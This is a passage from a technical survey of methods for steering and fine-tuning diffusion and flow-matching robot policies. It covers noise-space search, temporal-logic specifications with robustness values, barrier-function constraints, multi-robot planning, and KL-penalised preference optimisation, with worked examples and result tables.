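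DPPO has to compute gradients through the denoising network, whereas DSRL only runs that network forwards, so it can steer a policy whose weights are inaccessible as long as the user can set the noise. DSRL cannot adapt to a new objective immediately, because its small policy needs a reward and trial runs for each one. FlowDAgger replaces the trial runs with human corrections, which it converts into the noise that would have produced them. It scored 78.5% on the connector tasks, a real gain over the frozen policy but the smallest among the methods that used corrections. The comparison put FlowDAgger at some disadvantage, since it could use only corrections that lasted a full 50 commands, and many were shorter.

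Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, present INSPO, which searches for suitable noise at each control step. It works with policies that turn noise into a chunk of actions in a single network pass. Such policies have no intermediate steps to guide, but differentiating through one pass takes little compute. INSPO starts from 8 to 32 random noises, computes the motion each would cause, and adjusts them by gradient descent to reduce violations of the constraint. After a set minimum number of updates, it stops once at least one chunk is safe for the commands about to be executed, and it picks the safe chunk whose noise has moved least. It carries half of the noises over to the next control step to save computation.

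The search has to keep the starting noise similar to the noise used in training. Gaussian noise in many dimensions lies almost entirely near a sphere, with a radius of about 7.5 for the 56-dimensional chunk described earlier, so the policy was trained on almost no noise from elsewhere. INSPO penalises noise that leaves the sphere. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), which also plans over the starting noise, moves every proposal back onto the sphere.

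Chen, Ruan and Kingston tested all three kinds of steering on the same tasks, with obstacles absent from the training data. In Push-T, the score is how much of the target the block covers. In LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated arm moves objects as instructed, and the score is the success rate. Any run with a collision scored zero.

| Method | Push-T: score | Runs with a collision | Seconds per control step | LIBERO-Spatial: success | Runs with a collision | Seconds per control step |
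|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy, unsteered | 15 | 76% | 0.01 | 8% | 92% | 0.12 |
| Best of 32 chunks | 29 | 54% | 0.01 | 6% | 94% | 0.15 |
| Moving the chunk out of the obstacle | 47 | 28% | 0.01 | 60% | 14% | 2.22 |
| Gradient guidance, ten steps | 64 | 6% | 0.09 | 60% | 18% | 0.57 |
| INSPO (32 noises for Push-T, 8 for LIBERO-Spatial) | 69 | 0% | 0.03 | 86% | 2% | 0.43 |

The guided policies are ordinary diffusion and flow-matching policies, so the rows do not share a single base policy. If anything, this difference favours guidance on Push-T, where the diffusion policy scored 92 without obstacles and the one-step policy scored 81. Guidance was also sensitive to its strength. Multiplying the best setting by ten raised Push-T collisions from 6% to 52%. INSPO's time per step on LIBERO-Spatial varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.64 seconds, so some steps took far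 longer than the average. On a real arm lifting a block past an obstacle, INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, selection in 4 and the unsteered policy in 2.

Selection did well on connectors but badly here because the base policy here is weaker. If a policy usually succeeds, at least one of five sampled chunks is probably good. The unsteered policy here collides in 92% of runs, so it produces few good chunks to choose from, and small errors add up over many control steps.

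Some methods intervene somewhere other than the starting noise. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) argues that changing this noise has little effect on the finished action, so it adds learned offsets inside the network at every denoising step. *SteerAct* (2026) also edits the network's internal features, using their recent history to decide when and how strongly to intervene. *RoboPrompt* (2026) leaves the network unchanged and turns a few human inputs into a rough draft of the motion, which the frozen policy then refines. The user controls how much of the draft is kept by setting how much noise to add to it.

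### Gradients, samples or trial runs

The methods differ in what someone has to provide before a new wish can take effect.

| Mechanism | Access to the policy | What the objective must provide | Extra work per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance | Every denoising step | A gradient that behaves well on noisy or estimated chunks | A gradient at each step, sometimes with repeated steps |
| Selection | Finished chunks only | A ranking | Several chunks, plus the verifier |
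| Learned noise (DSRL) | The starting noise | A reward, and trial runs to learn from | One pass of a small network |
| Noise search (INSPO) | Gradients through a one-step policy | A gradient, and a model of how commands move the robot | Repeated passes forwards and backwards |

DSRL is too slow to set up for a request that arrives mid-task. If the base policy often does the right thing by chance, selection is the simplest option and the hardest to get wrong. Gradient guidance and noise search suit requests that the policy seldom meets by chance, but each needs a differentiable objective. Such an objective is easy to write for "stay away from this box" but much harder for "wipe the table only after the cups are off it", which depends on the order of events.

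## The case for stating the requirement as a formal specification

"Wipe the table only after the cups are off it" is a rule rather than a preference. A program can check whether a robot followed it by comparing the time the last cup left the table with the time the wiping began, so nobody has to compare videos. People who favour formal specifications want to state such requirements as rules from the start, instead of hoping that a policy learns them from examples.

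A rule such as "stay out of this region" also applies to every point of the workspace, including points that no data covers, whereas FDPP's learned reward stayed near zero wherever the base policy had never been. Rules can be joined with "and" to make new ones, and they are easy to change. Widening a clearance from 1 metre to 1.5 means editing one number, while FDPP used 1,024 comparisons for each preference.

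Ordinary language is often too imprecise to state a task's requirements, as *Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) argues. A drone told to circle a table can do so and still fly too close to it or return to base too late.

### Zones, order and deadlines

The simplest specification is a keep-out constraint. It uses a function b(x) of the robot's position that is negative inside the forbidden zone and positive outside, and requires b(x) ≥ 0 at every moment. For a round obstacle, b(x) can be the distance to the obstacle's centre minus its radius.

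Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds order. It starts from statements that are true or false at each time step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It also has four temporal operators:

- "Always p" requires p at every step from now on.
- "Eventually p" requires p at some step.
- "Next p" requires p at the following step.
- "p until q" requires p at every step before q becomes true, and requires q to become true.

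The wiping rule becomes "not wiping, until the table is clear". The formal "until" also requires that the table eventually be clear, which is easy to miss. A robot that never clears the table and never wipes it therefore violates the formula, even though it does nothing the English sentence forbids.

Signal temporal logic (STL) uses measured quantities instead of true-or-false statements and attaches time windows to its operators. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) gives the example of reaching a goal within five seconds while staying in a safe region throughout. In STL, this is "eventually, between 0 and 5 seconds, at the goal" and "always, between 0 and 5 seconds, safe".

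### The robustness value

A checker that outputs only "satisfied" or "violated" is little help to a sampler that has to improve a motion. The robustness value ρ is a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies a formula and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin. The rules for computing it follow the structure of the formula:

- For a threshold such as "at least 1 metre from the wall", ρ at each step is the measured distance minus 1.
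- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

Take the requirement "always stay 1 metre from the wall, and eventually reach the goal", where the goal is a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres. A robot makes a trajectory of four steps:

| Step | Distance from wall (m) | Minus 1 m | Distance from goal centre (m) | 0.5 m minus that distance |
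|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the third column, 0.2. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the last column, 0.4. "And" takes the smaller of these, so the robustness value is 0.2. The robot satisfies the requirement, and it comes closest to violating it at step 3, where it exceeds the minimum distance from the wall by 20 centimetres. If it had passed 0.7 metres from the wall at that step, the value would have been −0.3, no matter how well it then reached the goal.

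The value depends on a single step, so its gradient would move only that step. Most methods therefore use soft versions of the minimum and maximum that give every step some influence. A common soft maximum is (1/κ) log Σ exp(κρ_t), which gets closer to the exact maximum as κ increases but slightly overestimates it. If all four steps end 0.1 metres outside the goal, the exact value of "eventually reach the goal" is −0.1, but at κ = 10 the soft value is +0.04. The soft value can guide a sampler, but the final check should use the exact value.

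### Guiding the sampler with a formula

Feng, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *LTLDoG*, use this value as the objective for gradient guidance. Their main base model is Diffuser, a planner that generates a whole path of future positions, so the formula can refer to where the robot will be. At each denoising step, the sampler estimates the clean path, evaluates the formula on it with soft minima and maxima, and moves the noisy path along the gradient. A user can supply a new formula at run time. (For policies that output only commands, Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, predict the positions with a separate learned model.)

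When no differentiable test is available for a statement in the formula, a second version of LTLDoG trains a network to predict the robustness value from a noisy path and a graph of the formula. The network can handle new formulas if they share a template with those in training. Predicting the robustness value also works better than predicting only whether the path satisfies the formula. In the smallest maze, the robot satisfied 52% of new formulas when the network predicted the value and 42% when it predicted yes or no.

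Guidance makes a path more likely to satisfy the formula but does not guarantee it. The method treats the probability that a path satisfies the formula as proportional to exp(ρ). At a guidance strength of 1, guidance raises the probability of a path that complies by 0.2 (ρ = 0.2), relative to one that violates the formula by 0.3 (ρ = −0.3), by a factor of only e^0.5, or about 1.65.

The tests used random formulas that list regions to visit in order and regions to avoid on the way to each, such as "avoid region 3 until reaching region 5, then avoid region 2 until reaching region 0". There were 200 formulas for three simulated mazes and 36 for Push-T. The table covers the 20% of formulas that Feng and colleagues held out of training. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the share of plans that satisfied the formula and the second is the share of executed runs that did.

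| Task | No guidance | LTLDoG, direct evaluation | LTLDoG, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 34%, 34% | 83%, 57% | 58%, 52% |
| Medium maze | 12%, 10% | 68%, 29% | 43%, 31% |
| Large maze | 12%, 12% | 67%, 25% | 58%, 39% |
| Push-T (runs only) | 31% | 43% | 66% |

Both versions beat the unguided model in every maze, but in the two larger mazes most runs still violated the formula. Some formulas were impossible to satisfy from the robot's starting point, which lowers every figure. Rules that only required avoiding certain regions were easier to satisfy. In Push-T, guidance raised the share of runs that avoided the forbidden regions from 35% to 86%, while the block's final coverage of the target fell only from 0.94 to 0.89.

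Feng and colleagues also tried the method on a four-legged robot in a mock apartment and an office. In one task, the robot carried a load and had to stay out of a narrow passageway until it had been to the kitchen. Guided paths satisfied their formulas in 22 of 24 trials in the apartment and 23 of 24 in the office. Unguided paths always reached the goal but never satisfied the formula. These rates slightly overstate the method's performance because the researchers picked feasible paths in simulation before running them.

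### Building long behaviour from short skills

LTLDoG makes one fixed-length plan and then executes it. A long formula may need more steps than the plan has, and LTLDoG doesn't replan if the robot strays from the path. *Diffusion Meets Options* (Feng, Luan and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with DOPPLER, which plans one short stretch of motion, called an option, at a time. A diffusion model proposes several options, a value network picks one, and the robot executes it before the process repeats.

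The right choice depends on what has already happened. Entering the passageway is a violation before the robot has visited the kitchen and harmless afterwards, so the robot's position alone is not enough to choose by. DOPPLER therefore rewrites the formula as the robot moves, a procedure called progression. At each step it applies

prog(p until q) = prog(q) or ( prog(p) and (p until q) )

Reaching the kitchen turns the formula "avoid the passageway until the kitchen" into "true", entering the passageway first turns it into "false", and anything else leaves it unchanged. The value network takes the position, the remaining formula and an option as input, and learns from a reward of 1 for making the formula true and −1 for making it false. Training uses only recorded motion, which need not come from an expert or satisfy any particular formula.

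The proposed options are often similar, which leaves the value network few distinct options to choose from. DOPPLER measures the similarity between every pair of options during denoising and pushes them apart. On held-out formulas in the large maze, this cut the average length of a successful run from 647 steps to 517. Feng and colleagues also tried guiding the options with the value network's gradient, which did much worse than choosing among sampled options.

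In Push-T, DOPPLER satisfied 94% of held-out formulas, compared with 63% for the better version of LTLDoG and 33% for the unguided policy. The held-out set contains only about seven formulas, and on the training formulas DOPPLER's lead over LTLDoG was about half as large, at 87% to 72%. On the four-legged robot, with 80 runs per method, the difference was larger still:

| Setting | LTLDoG | DOPPLER |
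|---|---|---|
| Apartment | 70% | 95% |
| Apartment, robot moved by hand during the run | 45% | 95% |
| Office | 30% | 95% |
| Office, robot moved by hand during the run | 15% | 85% |

LTLDoG did far better in its own paper, where the formulas were shorter and the researchers had screened the paths. Most of DOPPLER's few failures happened in places unlike its training data, where the diffusion model had difficulty generating a valid option. Like other methods that reuse a trained model, DOPPLER can only combine fragments of behaviour found in its training data.

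### Barriers inside the denoising steps

For a keep-out zone, a user may want a guarantee, not just a high satisfaction rate. Control engineers typically use a control barrier function b(x) for this, and *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (2026) lists several methods that bring it to diffusion planning. The technique limits how fast b(x) may fall. The robot must approach the obstacle more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge b(x) cannot fall at all, so a robot that starts outside the zone never enters it.

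*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this limit to denoising steps instead of to the robot's movement through the world. A plan is a list of future positions, which shift as the sampler removes noise. Many of them are inside obstacles at first because the plan starts as random noise. The method must move them out before denoising ends and then keep them out. The paper calls this finite-time diffusion invariance, meaning that from some denoising step through the last, every position in the plan satisfies b(x) ≥ 0.

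Let v be the rate at which a planned position x shifts during denoising. The condition is

∇b(x)·v + ε( b(x) − m ) ≥ 0

where m is a small target margin and ε sets the pace. The first term is the rate at which b changes. For a position that starts with b below m, the condition makes the shortfall m − b shrink exponentially, so after N denoising steps

b_final ≥ m − (m − b_start) e^(−εN)

The theorem guarantees diffusion invariance if the condition holds at every position and step and m is large enough to keep the right-hand side nonnegative. Suppose a position starts 2 metres inside an obstacle, with m = 0.1 and εN = 5. The shortfall shrinks from 2.1 to 0.014, so the position ends at least 8.6 centimetres outside. With m = 0, it could end 1.3 centimetres inside. The first version of *SafeDiffuser* (2023) had no such margin. It guaranteed invariance only "with almost probability 1", and its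 worst plans in a maze ended slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. In the 2025 version, the worst margin of the variant that uses this condition was 0.01.

To enforce the condition, the sampler computes the network's proposed step and then solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest step that satisfies the condition. This raised the time per denoising step in the maze from 0.006 to 0.106 seconds. When at most two constraints matter at once, a formula gives the solution directly and the time falls to 0.007 seconds.

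If denoising steps are small, the guarantee covers the positions in the plan, but not the motion between them or what the robot does with the plan. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) raises this objection, and *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) places barrier conditions between consecutive planned positions instead.

A plan can also satisfy the condition and still be useless. Suppose that most of a path settles to the right of an obstacle, but noise has put one position on the left. That position can't cross the obstacle, because crossing would make b negative. It stays at the obstacle's left edge, and the finished path jumps through the obstacle to reach it and then jumps back. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap and define it as a position that is on the boundary and more than a set distance from the one before it.

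Two variants let positions cross obstacles early in denoising. The relaxed version adds a slack term to the condition b ≥ 0, with a weight that falls to zero before the last steps. The time-varying version replaces the condition with b ≥ σ, where σ starts low enough that the initial noise satisfies it and rises to 0 by the end. Both keep the guarantee for the finished plan.

| Version | Plans with a trapped position | Plans with two or more |
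|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100% | 100% |
| Relaxed | 46% | 17% |
| Time-varying | 47% | 21% |
| Relaxed, last ten steps only | 39% | 8% |

The variants make traps less common, but more than a third of plans still contain them. All versions scored between 1.52 and 1.59 in the maze, compared with 1.60 for the unconstrained planner. Ordinary gradient guidance scored 0.38 and still violated the constraints. In simulated walking under a low roof, where traps do not arise, the basic version prevented every violation and lowered the score only slightly. In a simulated manipulation task with joint limits, the basic version raised the reward from 0.65 to 0.93, perhaps because keeping to the limits also prevents collisions.

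Feng and colleagues compared the 2023 version of SafeDiffuser with LTLDoG on a maze with three forbidden blocks. Both methods satisfied the constraint in about 99% of plans. In executed runs, SafeDiffuser satisfied it 12% of the time, and the two versions of LTLDoG 73% and 92%. They observed that SafeDiffuser's paths were discontinuous and deviated only locally around the blocks, which fits the account of traps. SafeDiffuser also needs constraints that are differentiable and known in advance, and it cannot express an order of events.

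### Many robots at once

A team of robots needs a rule for each robot and another that no two robots collide. Exact optimisation methods can handle such problems for a few robots, but the number of variables grows with the number of robot pairs. Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, avoid this growth with DIFF-MA, whose diffusion model learns only from 10,000 single-robot paths through random sequences of three regions.

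To plan for a team, DIFF-MA denoises one path per robot in parallel and guides the paths together. The guidance uses the sum of the robots' robustness values and, in the last fifth of the denoising steps, also accounts for interactions between robots. It does this by simulating the team following the current plans under its real collision-avoidance controller and penalising differences between the planned and simulated paths. Plans that send two robots through the same gap at once score badly because the controller makes one of them swerve off its planned path.

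Eappen and colleagues note that earlier guided planners satisfied single-robot formulas only 50% to 80% of the time, and that the chance of all robots satisfying theirs falls with each robot added. DIFF-MA therefore samples repeatedly, drawing eight joint plans per attempt and keeping the one with the highest exact robustness value. Robots whose plans satisfy their formulas keep those plans, and the others try again, up to 40 times. A plan that passes is certified to satisfy its formula, but the robot may still violate the formula when it carries the plan out.

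In the tests, each simulated car had its own task, such as visiting three regions in order, patrolling them in a loop, or completing either of two pairs. A run succeeded if every car satisfied its formula and none collided. With 32 cars, DIFF-MA succeeded at least 84% of the time on every type of task. The best conventional planner, which plans for each car separately, averaged 64%. A version of DIFF-MA that also planned for each car separately, much like LTLDoG with resampling, stayed below 79%. All the methods used the same controller to avoid collisions, so the difference comes from planning jointly. DIFF-MA computed its plans in about one second, while the conventional planner took more than ten, but DIFF-MA's paths were about 48% longer.

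Some rules apply to the team as a whole, such as "at least eight cars visit this region". The conventional planner had to be told which car should do what, and even with the best of three assignments it fell more than 30% behind DIFF-MA at 32 cars. With 128 cars on a larger map, DIFF-MA lost its advantage. Its safety rate was only 42%, compared with 95% at 32 cars, because the controller could not keep so many cars apart. *MA-SafeDiffuser*, by Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, similarly extends SafeDiffuser's barrier conditions to teams.

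### A policy that takes a formula as input

All of these methods need extra computation while the robot is running. *Logic-VLA* moves that computation into training, where π0.5 learns to take an STL formula as input alongside the instruction. A user can then change the formula without retraining or guidance, much as AlignDiff's users could change the requested speed.

The formula is represented as a graph with a node for each operator and threshold. An encoder turns the graph into tokens, which the policy processes together with the images and the instruction. The encoder is first trained to predict the robustness values of recorded trajectories, so that formulas with different consequences get different encodings.

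A checker evaluates a bank of random formulas on 3,000 recorded drone flights, which labels the data without human judgement. Training then has two stages. In the first, the policy receives a formula as input and imitates flights that satisfy it. The second is preference training on about 13,500 pairs of flights with the same instruction and similar starting conditions, in which one flight clearly satisfies the formula and the other clearly violates it.

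In the second stage, Wang and colleagues use flow-matching loss in place of the probability of an action chunk. Let ℓ be the average loss over chunks sampled from a whole flight. The score of a flight is

q = ℓ_ref − ℓ_new

where the reference is the policy after the first stage. The margin is Δ = β(q⁺ − q⁻), with plus for the satisfying flight and minus for the violating one. DPO would keep pushing this margin up. Wang and colleagues instead use identity preference optimization (IPO), which pulls it toward a fixed target and stops there.

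They also add an anchor on the satisfying flight,

max( 0, ℓ_new⁺ − ℓ_ref⁺ )

which penalises the policy only when it reproduces that flight worse than the reference did. In the earlier DPO example, a network whose error on the preferred chunk rose from 0.12 to 0.16 had the same loss as one that improved on it. The anchor charges the first network 0.04 and the second nothing. FlowPRO's penalty serves the same purpose, but it limits movement in both directions and on both chunks.

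A weakness in the derivation is that the method evaluates both flights' chunks with the camera images from the satisfying flight. This meets DPO's requirement that both sides of the comparison share a situation, but once the flights have diverged, the drone never flew the rejected chunk from that view.

The tests took place in ten simulated warehouses with six navigation tasks. Each cell gives the share of flights that satisfied the formula, then the share that completed the ordinary task.

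| Method | Formulas from training | New thresholds and times | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without the formula | 41%, 91% | 50%, 94% | 57%, 89% |
| Imitation of satisfying flights | 62%, 87% | 60%, 91% | 65%, 85% |
| Imitation plus maximising robustness | 76%, 69% | 71%, 76% | 78%, 69% |
| The same, with double weight on robustness | 79%, 45% | 72%, 47% | 82%, 42% |
| Logic-VLA | 82%, 89% | 75%, 92% | 82%, 88% |

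The policy without the formula already satisfied about half of the formulas by chance, so many of them were undemanding. Logic-VLA satisfied the formulas only slightly more often than the double-weighted baseline, and practically no more often on new structures. The two differ much more on the ordinary task, where Logic-VLA's completion rate fell by less than two percentage points while the baseline lost about half of its completions. Maximising robustness rewards a drone for clearing a threshold by 3 metres when 10 centimetres would do, and the extra distance takes it away from its targets. The robustness value is therefore a good way to sort flights into satisfying and violating ones, but a poor reward to maximise without limit.

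When Wang and colleagues wrote the formula into the instruction as text instead of using the encoder, satisfaction fell from 82% to 67% on training formulas and from 75% to 70% on new thresholds. The evidence for new formula structures is weaker because all of them came from three templates.

Logic-VLA still breaks between 18% and 25% of its formulas, so a user who needs a guarantee would have to add a checker or a barrier. All of its formulas set limits on the drone's coordinates, such as "height above 2 metres", and none tested the clearance from a table that motivates the paper. The simulator also moved the drone directly to each predicted position, leaving out flight dynamics.

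### What is hard to write down

A specification has to be written correctly to be useful, and people are poor at checking specifications written in temporal logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of signal temporal logic (STL) constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the specifications, so they did worst on the faulty ones, which are the ones that checking is meant to catch.

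Specialists also make mistakes when writing formulas. In *LTLDoG*, the printed formula for the maze with three forbidden blocks only bars the robot from being in all three at once, which is impossible. It needs "or" where it has "and". The printed formula for the office requires the door and then the seat, while the caption describes the opposite order. The results suggest that at least the first is only a misprint, because a checker using it would have passed every path, but a robot given either formula would have followed it as written.

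Other wishes are hard or impossible to write as formulas. Each threshold needs a quantity that a program can measure, and a T-shirt has no coordinate for how it has been folded. Someone could describe one folding style as a sequence of picks and places, each within a few centimetres of a seam, but the checker would need a vision model to find the seams on crumpled cloth and would be no more reliable than that model. The formula would also reject a fold that put a sleeve 1 centimetre outside the limit, even if the user liked it just as well. "Neatly" and "the way I usually do it" have no obvious thresholds, and neither does humanness, which AlignDiff's crowd workers could rank without defining. For requirements like these, showing the robot examples or comparing its attempts takes less effort than writing a rule and probably captures more of what the user means.

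## Which penalty keeps a fine-tuned policy competent

Learning from comparisons or from a score changes the policy's weights, so either can damage skills the policy already had. When Chen and colleagues trained with a learned reward and a weak KL penalty, the robot lost its ability to push the block. Direct training with DPO seems to protect against this, because DPO starts from an objective with a KL penalty. But researchers disagree about whether that protection still works in the loss for diffusion policies, and about what to add if it doesn't.

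### A lower loss from a worse policy

In the preference pair used earlier, the base policy's errors are 0.12 on the preferred chunk and 0.11 on the rejected one. If training raises these errors to 0.20 and 0.40, the bracket in the Diffusion-DPO loss becomes (0.20 − 0.12) − (0.40 − 0.11) = −0.21. At a scale of 20, the margin is 4.2 and the loss is about 0.015, compared with 0.26 for the earlier policy that cut its error on the preferred chunk to 0.10. The loss is therefore lower for the policy that got worse on both chunks, even though its denoising error suggests that the preferred action has become less likely.

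Probabilities add up to 1, so if both chunks become less likely, other chunks must become more likely. In a 56-dimensional space of chunks, most of the alternatives are motions that nobody demonstrated.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, worked out when this happens. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two errors. A small training step of size η lowers the first error and raises the second, which changes the preferred error by about

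−η ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

The error on the preferred chunk rises whenever g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². For example, if g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the product is 2 and the squared length is 1. The risk is greatest when the two chunks affect the network in similar ways and the rejected one has the larger gradient. The gradient of a squared error tends to grow with the error, so raising the error on the rejected chunk can worsen the imbalance. *DenseDPO* (2025) describes this problem in video models. Where two clips share the same pixels but the model's error is higher on the rejected clip, that clip dominates the gradient and the model unlearns real data. Two action chunks that share an approach motion could cause the same problem.

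Fu and colleagues multiply g⁻ by a factor of at most ‖g⁺‖²/(g⁺·g⁻), which is 0.5 in the example. If the steps are small, this keeps the preferred error from rising. To save time, they estimate the factor from gradients at the network's output, so the guarantee is approximate.

### Why the reference policy may not hold the new one back

According to Lai and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO keeps the policy anchored to the reference, because the loss measures every improvement relative to it. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, dispute this. Their argument is easiest to follow if the loss is rearranged:

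L = −E log σ( −B [ (e_θ(A⁺) − e_θ(A⁻)) − (e_ref(A⁺) − e_ref(A⁻)) ] )

The second difference doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so it is a fixed offset, 0.01 in the example, and doesn't penalize the policy for raising both errors.

A policy with a single output v shows where this can lead. Let v = +1 be the right-hand pass that the user prefers and v = −1 the left-hand pass. Without the logistic function, the part of the loss that training can change is

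(v − 1)² − (v + 1)² = −4v

This loss falls without limit as v grows, so training steers the policy further and further right, well past the demonstrated route. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a simplified DPO loss for flow matching, which can lack a lower bound. The logistic function shrinks the gradient as the margin grows, which slows the drift but does not reverse it.

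The offset still matters because it starts every pair at a margin of zero, which gives them all the same initial weight. Without it, at a scale of 500, a pair that the base policy ranks wrongly by 0.01 starts with about 150 times the weight of one that it ranks correctly by 0.01.

### Continuing to imitate the data

Shan and colleagues' method, FKPD, replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward one. Its stated aim is to maximise

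E_π[r] − μ KL(π_ref‖π)

where μ is the weight of the penalty. The divergence splits into two parts:

KL(π_ref‖π) = E_ref[log π_ref] − E_ref[log π]

The first part of the forward KL penalty is constant, and the second measures how likely the base policy's behaviour is under the new policy. Since the base policy imitates a dataset D, Shan and colleagues sample from D instead of from the base policy. Raising the probability of recorded actions is ordinary imitation, so the penalty becomes the standard noise-prediction loss. In practice, using the penalty means continuing to train on the original recordings, including those the user dislikes.

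For the reward, they drop the reference policy and add a bonus for randomness, then follow the same steps as in DPO. The combined loss, leaving out a constant that they set to zero, is

−E log σ( −ρ [ e_θ(A⁺) − e_θ(A⁻) + μ ē_θ(D) ] )

Here ē_θ(D) is the average error on the dataset, ρ is a scale, and A⁺ and A⁻ stand for all the actions in a segment of behaviour. This loss does not exactly optimise the stated aim, because the derivation treats the reward and the penalty separately.

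The size of μ changes what the loss does. The preference pairs come from the same recordings as D, so ē_θ(D) is roughly the average of the preferred and rejected errors. If the logistic function also stays roughly linear, as Shan and colleagues intend, the bracket averages to

(1 + μ/2) e_θ(A⁺) − (1 − μ/2) e_θ(A⁻)

At μ = 0 this is pure contrast between preferred and rejected segments. At μ = 2 the rejected term vanishes, leaving only imitation of the preferred segments. In the one-output example, the best v is 2/μ, so the policy lands exactly on the right-hand pass (v = 1) when μ = 2 and overshoots to v = 2 when μ = 1. FKPD used μ = 2 for simulated walking and running, 1 for five of its six manipulation tasks, and 0.1 for the sixth. On walking and running, it may therefore come close to imitating the preferred behaviour, with some extra weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

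### FKPD's results

The manipulation tasks come from MetaWorld and use the same kind of recordings and scripted regret labels as contrastive preference learning (CPL). The table gives their success rates in percent for the version with 20,000 segments, each used in a single comparison. The walking and running tasks come from D4RL, and their figures are normalised scores. "Expert" marks data that include expert behaviour, and "replay" marks data from a policy that was still learning.

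| Task | Imitation of preferred segments | Reward learned first | CPL | FKPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 67.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| Button Press | 21.4 | 19.5 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| Door Open | 63.6 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 84.3 |
| Drawer Open | 63.5 | 76.2 | 79.1 | 91.3 |
| Plate Slide | 41.9 | 55.5 | 56.4 | 66.3 |
| Sweep Into | 50.9 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 76.3 |
| Walker2d, expert | 82.9 | 109.8 | 107.9 | 107.8 |
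| Hopper, expert | 48.3 | 84.5 | 64.5 | 80.5 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 68.5 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, replay | 33.9 | 71.2 | 48.3 | 69.3 |
| Hopper, replay | 57.6 | 68.9 | 111.2 | 100.7 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 34.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 45.5 |

FKPD did best on four of the six manipulation tasks, and again on four of six with fewer segments (2,500) and more comparisons. On D4RL it beat CPL on four tasks (the paper's text reports five), one of them by only 0.2 points. In further tests, CPL did better on two pen-handling tasks and FKPD on two kitchen tasks.

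These comparisons are weak evidence about the penalty's effect. CPL uses a simple Gaussian policy, so FKPD's lead could come from its diffusion policy. On D4RL, the lead could also come from the critic that FKPD learned from the preferences and used to filter out poor actions.

An ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, better isolates the penalty's effect. Shan and colleagues trained diffusion policies with FKPD, with the Diffusion-DPO loss, and with no penalty, then measured how much performance changed during alignment. The ± figures are standard errors over three training runs.

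| Task | Forward KL (FKPD) | Diffusion-DPO loss | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40% ± 4 | +22% ± 9 | −42% ± 26 |
| Drawer Open | +47% ± 4 | +7% ± 3 | −74% ± 25 |
| Button Press | +59% ± 22 | +61% ± 21 | −100% ± 0 |
| Walker2d, replay | +75% ± 5 | −89% ± 12 | −95% ± 7 |
| Hopper, replay | +65% ± 13 | −34% ± 18 | −98% ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | +15% ± 1 | −45% ± 54 | −101% ± 9 |

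FKPD clearly outperformed Diffusion-DPO on Drawer Open, Walker2d and Hopper. The two penalties tied on Button Press, and the Diffusion-DPO result for HalfCheetah varied too much between runs for a useful comparison. Shan and colleagues also tracked denoising errors on Drawer Open and Walker2d. Under the Diffusion-DPO loss, the policy ranked more pairs correctly, but its errors on both preferred and rejected segments rose, as in the worked example. Both effects were stronger without a penalty. FKPD improved the ranking without a large rise in either error. These results make their explanation of the performance gap convincing.

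The size of the gap is less certain. The paper lists FKPD's settings for every task but none for the two alternative losses, and a poorly chosen scale could by itself make a policy collapse. FKPD is sensitive to tuning too. On Door Open, success fell from 84% at a penalty weight of 1 to 77% at 1.25 and 78% at 0.75. The three manipulation tasks in the ablation are also the ones the paper identifies as FKPD's strongest.

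The Button Press results also show that the offset does more than Shan and colleagues suggest. Performance rose by 61% with the offset, but the policy failed completely without it. The weighting of pairs described above may explain part of this difference, though the unknown settings could also matter.

### Forward and reverse mean different things here

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion for image models. They argue that Diffusion-DPO performs poorly because it minimises a forward KL divergence, and propose a reverse KL loss, DMPO. Shan and colleagues, by contrast, criticise Diffusion-DPO for using reverse KL.

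Both descriptions are defensible because DPO involves two divergences. The first is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which together with the reward defines an ideal policy π*. Training then fits the new policy to π*, which involves the second divergence. In Diffusion-DPO the penalty is reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref). Li and colleagues show that, with many samples per situation instead of two, the fitting step minimises a forward KL from the ideal policy to a version of the new policy.

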